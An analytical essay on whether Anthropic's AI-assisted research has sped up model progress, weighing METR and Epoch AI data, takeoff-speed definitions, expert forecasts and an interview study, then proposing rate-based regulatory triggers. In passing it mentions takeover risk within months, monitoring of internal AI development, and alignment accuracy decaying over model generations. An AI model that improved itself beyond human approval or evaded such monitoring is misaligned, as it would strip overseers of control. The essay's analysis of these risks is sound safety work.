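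Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress before October 2025, while the August report compares research with AI to research without it. Suppose the current rate is twice the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the current rate would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The difference between these two figures would be somewhat smaller if we counted the help AI already gave in the earlier period.

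The estimates in Anthropic's successive system cards are also unsettled. In April, the Mythos Preview card gave accelerations from 1.86 to 4.28. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only about one point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. In September, the Opus 5.5 card gave at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7. These estimates are not precise enough for a company to determine whether it has passed 2.

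### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI's data show that progress can speed up sharply for reasons other than the self-improvement loop. It compared several descriptions of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description used separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

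That acceleration was at least as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, and it began when AI was writing only a small part of the laboratories' code. A new method that people invent can therefore speed up progress without much help from the development loop.

The timing may also affect METR's comparison. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so METR's earlier period covers about eleven months before the release and eight months after. If reasoning models improve twice as fast as the others, continued progress at their pace would look like an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4 compared with that mixed period. The one-off jump has the opposite effect, because it makes the earlier period look faster. METR lists an unusually slow early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

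Across all companies' public models, the pace since the arrival of reasoning models looks steady. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. This doesn't contradict METR, which saw unreleased models, but outsiders can't confirm a recent doubling from the models they can use.

OpenAI's data are no clearer. Ramez Naam reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat, although OpenAI reports rising success rates in everyday use. Both sets of results measure how well models do the work, so neither shows whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before.

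Counting discoveries avoids the need for benchmarks. In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. The records of algorithms are the most relevant to the development loop, since better algorithms can go into the next model. Finding more proofs or software flaws would show that AI is useful, but might have no effect on later models. Discoveries can also increase because more people are looking for them, so even a clear rise would have to be compared with the effort behind it.

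The gap between tests and useful work is another reason to want such records. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test. The test scores would therefore overstate how useful the models were, and could measure how quickly the models improved only if that proportion stayed constant.

Models are also nearing the maximum scores on existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated too. When several models score close to the maximum, a test can't show much difference between them, so it may hide an acceleration just when people most need to detect it.

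### A step up or a rising rate

Overall, the evidence supports the view that Anthropic has sped up, with AI as the likely main cause. It doesn't yet show that the rate keeps rising, because METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the average rate after October 2025 with the average before it, and either a single jump or a continuing rise could produce the same average.

Suppose the old rate was 14 points a year. In one scenario, the rate jumps to 26.6 in October 2025 and stays there. In another, it rises steadily from 14 to about 39 over the following year. Both scenarios add 26.6 points by October 2026, an acceleration of 1.9. Halfway through the year, their scores differ by only about three points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. For example, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134.3 points, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7.

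There are some signs that the rate is rising. METR says its estimate could be too low, and one reason it gives is evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again. Adding the newest models also raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, as expected if progress were still speeding up. But the change is small compared with the uncertainty, and Anthropic's April figures had already included higher values.

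Another year of data would make the two histories much easier to tell apart. By October 2027, the models would gain about 27 more points if the rate stayed at its new level, or about 52 if it kept climbing as before.

Even 52 points would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic will probably keep buying chips and hiring people. To isolate the loop's contribution, researchers would need to know how much each of those inputs had grown and how much progress each had produced. Anthropic redacted that kind of data from METR's report.

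## What the choice of words does to takeoff forecasts

To forecast how long takeoff will last, someone who knows how fast a laboratory's models are improving still has to decide what to time, when to start timing and how the rate will change. Calling the process "iterative self-improvement" makes it sound slow but doesn't settle any of these choices.

### Two definitions of takeoff speed

Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by elapsed time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation for what happens in between:

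rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. As in Jones's growth model, progress speeds up only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

The term "iterative self-improvement" applies equally well to slow, moderate and fast takeoffs, as Bostrom defines them. Suppose superintelligence means a thousand times human-level ability, or about ten doublings above it, and every model helps build the next. If ability doubles every five years, takeoff lasts 50 years, which is slow. If it doubles every three months, takeoff lasts two and a half years, which is moderate. A fast takeoff of ten hours would require ability to double every hour, so improvements would have to take effect without a long training run.

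Paul Christiano instead defines a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be dramatic. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, whereas output growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

In an analysis for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for historical growth that was faster than "slow" by a general version of this test, meaning that output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before within four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other case, for which records are sparser, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A doubling that takes a thousand years can therefore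 count as fast by this test, though not by Bostrom's definition.

The two definitions can also give different results for AI. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If AI produces 1 per cent of world output, and each year its part quadruples while the rest grows by 3 per cent, total output rises from 100 to 106, 121 and 172 over the first three years, then to 367 in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally that forecasters rely too much on economic growth.

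Forecasts also depend on the starting point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. He gave a 30 per cent chance that it would go from 20 per cent of AI research to all of it in under three years. The two figures are consistent because he expected AI to automate its own field first. By the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be able to do more than a fifth of AI research.

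Anyone who concludes from the term "iterative self-improvement" that takeoff will be slow is therefore making an extra assumption, perhaps that research problems get harder as fast as models improve, or that companies will take decades to put AI to use. Both assumptions are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence.

### The trouble with "slow"

The word "slow" has already caused this kind of confusion among forecasters. The LessWrong contributor Raemon complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that he long took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, when the people who used the term mostly meant a smooth takeoff, without sudden jumps. He weakly expects smooth takeoffs to finish sooner, because AI would help with AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody would make serious use of it for research until near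 the end. He recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest. Each spot on the mountain is only slightly higher or lower than the spots a millimetre away, but skiing down it would still be terrifying.

Christiano popularised the term "slow takeoff", yet after METR's report on Anthropic he predicted very rapid progress very soon, said an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. A policymaker who knew him only as the leading advocate of slow takeoff would have badly underestimated how urgent he thought the situation was.

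### What drives the forecasts

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures, without dates. In the first, progress stalls because more computing and data don't give models the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since no capability it can measure has levelled off. In the second, efficiency gains keep compounding while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. In the third, models acquire the missing judgement and build their own successors, and the supply of computing largely determines how fast AI improves.

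Jack Clark, who co-wrote that analysis, had already estimated when something like the last future might arrive. In *Import AI 455*, he gives at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research with no human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect it in 2026. He thinks a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though perhaps only a model well behind the best.

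His forecast depends on the view that AI advances mostly through routine engineering. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to. Some of his own evidence shows that AI still trails human experts even at routine work. On a test of how well AI agents can fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent by April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts had tuned.

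The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, later pushed its dates back by about four years because its December 2025 model allowed for shortages of power, data centres and chips. The new model's representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The project shortened its timelines again after METR's report.

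The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this latest update goes slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, so the project's estimate is presumably 50 per cent or higher. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. He also thinks METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so people who changed their forecasts in response to METR should have done so earlier.

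In *AI as Normal Technology*, by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world at about the pace of electricity or the internet, because people adopt new technology slowly and progress runs into physical limits. They expect the same pace even if recursive self-improvement occurs.

| Forecast | What happens | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, stalled trend | Capabilities level off and existing models spread | Judgement doesn't come from scaling, or chips and power run short |
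| Anthropic, compounding gains | AI does most of the work and people direct it | AI keeps taking over the execution of research |
| Anthropic, full recursive self-improvement | AI builds its successors | Models learn research judgement |
| Clark | At least a 60 per cent chance of research without people by the end of 2028 | Routine engineering produces most progress |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder in 2031, superintelligence in 2034 | Physical shortages slow the software loop |
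| Mowshowitz | Nearly even odds of fully automated AI research in 2027 | Recent acceleration continues and nobody intervenes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Change at the pace of electricity or the internet | Adoption is slow and physical limits bind |

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Mowshowitz and Clark are closer than their language suggests. Both think fully automated AI research is more likely than not by the end of 2028, but Clark writes of crossing a Rubicon into a future that is nearly impossible to forecast, while Mowshowitz warns people not to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also seem to have estimates that are close but on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

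Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the others partly because they are timing AI's spread through society. An AI company could go from human-level to far superhuman systems in a year while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to reorganise. That would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but it might not count as a takeoff by Christiano's test, because output might never double in four years. Anthropic similarly says that even in the most extreme future it describes, the slowest parts of the process would set the pace most people feel. Even a far more intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

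They also disagree with the others about what "intelligence" means. In their view, AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Someone who accepts this will find the phrase "intelligence explosion" confused before seeing any data, so the dispute over it is partly about words, whereas how fast businesses adopt AI is a question of fact.

Whether the popular forecasts are too fast is also a question of fact. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performs far worse on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, he notes, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark data predicted. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable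 data, so he could be right about OpenAI while METR is right about Anthropic.

The most important factual question may be whether Anthropic's recent speed-up was a single jump or part of a continuing rise, and the choice of label doesn't help answer it. Mowshowitz observes that small changes in acceleration can change dates dramatically. Two scenarios fit an average speed-up of 1.9 times. In the first, Anthropic's models keep gaining 26.6 index points a year, and a capability 80 points away would arrive in three years. In the second, they have reached about 39 points a year and are still accelerating, so the same capability would arrive in about 17 months.

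### What 25 AI researchers thought

The people who build these systems disagree as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, and 25 accepted. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

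Participants heard a definition when a term first came up. One written version defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with capabilities growing exponentially and people eventually not needed in the process. The question script instead referred to "explosive growth" in capabilities "beyond our comprehension". Someone who expects capabilities to double at regular intervals could accept exponential growth and reject growth beyond comprehension. Field and colleagues didn't compare answers under the two wordings, so it is unknown whether the difference affected them.

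They also give no single count of how many participants thought automated research could lead to an explosion. All but two were comfortable discussing one, or at least speculating about it, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But in 16 transcripts, participants doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints. At least 14 people must therefore have done both, so a participant's willingness to discuss an explosion doesn't show that they expected one.

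Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their field through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas those are. A former researcher at one of the leading companies responded to scepticism by saying that people inside these companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.

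Company researchers may be better informed because they work close to the newest models, but participants also pointed out that strong believers tend to leave academia for these companies. The study can't separate the two explanations. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through professional contacts and recommendations. The first author alone developed and applied the categories, except that Claude classified the answers for the charts. The interviews also predate almost all of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

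Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, more than the number who believed in an explosion. Many worried that it would amplify other risks or that institutions would fail to keep up, both of which could happen without explosive growth.

### Does mild wording hide a transition?

One complaint about the term "iterative self-improvement" is that it still applies when the loop accelerates, so it doesn't indicate the change. Anthropic's engineers were using one model to help build the next in early 2025, and they were still doing so in October 2026, when their models were improving roughly twice as fast.

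The description "iterative self-improvement with humans in charge" could be accurate and still mislead a government. In the compounding future that Anthropic expects, people would still direct the research, but 100 of them could do the work of 100,000. The description leaves out that increase in output, and with it most of what a government would want to know.

The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the more dramatic terms. The Indian Express defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system developing its successor without human intervention, and reports that people remain in control at Anthropic. By that definition, recursive self-improvement still hadn't happened even as the pace doubled, so a reader waiting for it would have missed the acceleration as easily as one reassured by the milder term.

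A company researcher in the interviews criticised the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement isn't happening today but somebody will one day get it working. The researcher expected a much more gradual process. Mild wording suits a gradual process better, as long as people who use it also say how fast it is going.

### Alarm and marketing

The opposite complaint is that "recursive self-improvement" and "singularity" make ordinary automation sound frightening or impressive. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) shows how differently experts can describe the same work. John Thickstun describes a practice that is already years old. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", a remark Fortune put in the headline.

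Thickstun and Aguirre disagree partly because they use the term differently. Thickstun is talking about help from models, while Aguirre is talking about where he thinks that help will lead. But they would still disagree if they stopped using the term, because Thickstun says past attempts to have AI improve AI brought minor gains and no big creative leaps, while Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps.

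Strong words can make modest evidence seem stronger than it is. Clark uses the heading "The coding singularity" for a passage about rising scores on programming tests and longer tasks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, introduces METR's findings as possibly the scariest AI report she has seen. But she then explains the claim in ordinary language: better models do more of the research, the next model arrives sooner, and people have less time to check that each one is safe. Readers can assess that argument whatever they think of her introduction.

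The charge of marketing has some support too. Sceptical interviewees said that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. According to KSL, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the month METR published its findings. But Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence for its speed-up, and METR judged that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. A company that only wanted to look fast would be unlikely to have done either. Anthropic may have had other commercial reasons, such as keeping its methods from competitors, so this doesn't prove good faith, but it is some evidence that the acceleration isn't merely a sales pitch.

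Dramatic words can also put people off. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Two of the 25 participants disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Another defended "singularity" because they couldn't picture what would follow once a system improved itself so quickly. If the vocabulary keeps sceptical academics out of the discussion, forecasts will come mostly from people who already expect rapid change.

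All of this is argument and anecdote. Raemon was confident enough to offer a bet that "slow takeoff" would have real-world consequences, but neither he nor the other writers measured whether a term changes anybody's forecast. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing several groups the same figures on Anthropic's progress, describing the process to each group with a different term, and asking how likely particular capabilities are by particular dates. Any difference between the groups' answers would be due to the wording.

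### Why a measured rate makes a better trigger

Policymakers can't wait for everyone to agree on what the terms mean. A rule that applies "when recursive self-improvement begins" could have taken effect years ago, if the term covers any help from AI in developing AI, or might not take effect until people no longer take part. Field and colleagues quote an international statement by AI scientists that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A laboratory could use AI to develop models two or ten times as fast and still comply, because its staff approve each new model.

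Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it is a rate, two years of progress in one year, and doesn't depend on whether people call the process iterative or recursive. Rodriguez reports that by the time the company reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

The rate of improvement also determines how much time people have to respond. If new security measures take a year to install, models will gain 14 index points in that time at the slower rate and 26.6 at the faster one. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in the post on X that ETV Bharat reproduced that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

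For some risks, the number of generations matters more than index points. Clark imagines a method of keeping AI aligned with human intentions that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. A laboratory would take 25 years to reach the fiftieth generation at two generations a year, but less than a year at one a week, so a regulator would want to know the generation time.

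A forecaster in the interviews warned that the more concrete a red line is, the further it drifts from the abstract risk people are worried about. OpenAI's proposal for measuring the pace of progress illustrates this problem. According to *AI #196*, Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI has published how its models' pretraining perplexity has improved over time and has called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It is precise, but a measure of pretraining alone would miss gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which contributed much to the jump in capabilities that came with reasoning models.

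A rule also has to specify what happens when the measurement is uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic, for example, ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. That range would require a company to act if the standard is that it must act unless evaluators can rule out a doubling, but not if it must act only once they are confident of one. The rule's writers should choose between these standards in advance, since a company close to the threshold has an interest in the more lenient one. They should also fix the baseline period and let someone outside the company do the measuring.

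Anthropic similarly says that any credible pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The interviewees were divided over red lines, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. A rate-based rule would also need those reports.

Even models that improve at a steady pace will become capable of serious harm if they improve for long enough, so regulators would need to test what models can do as well as measure how fast they are changing.
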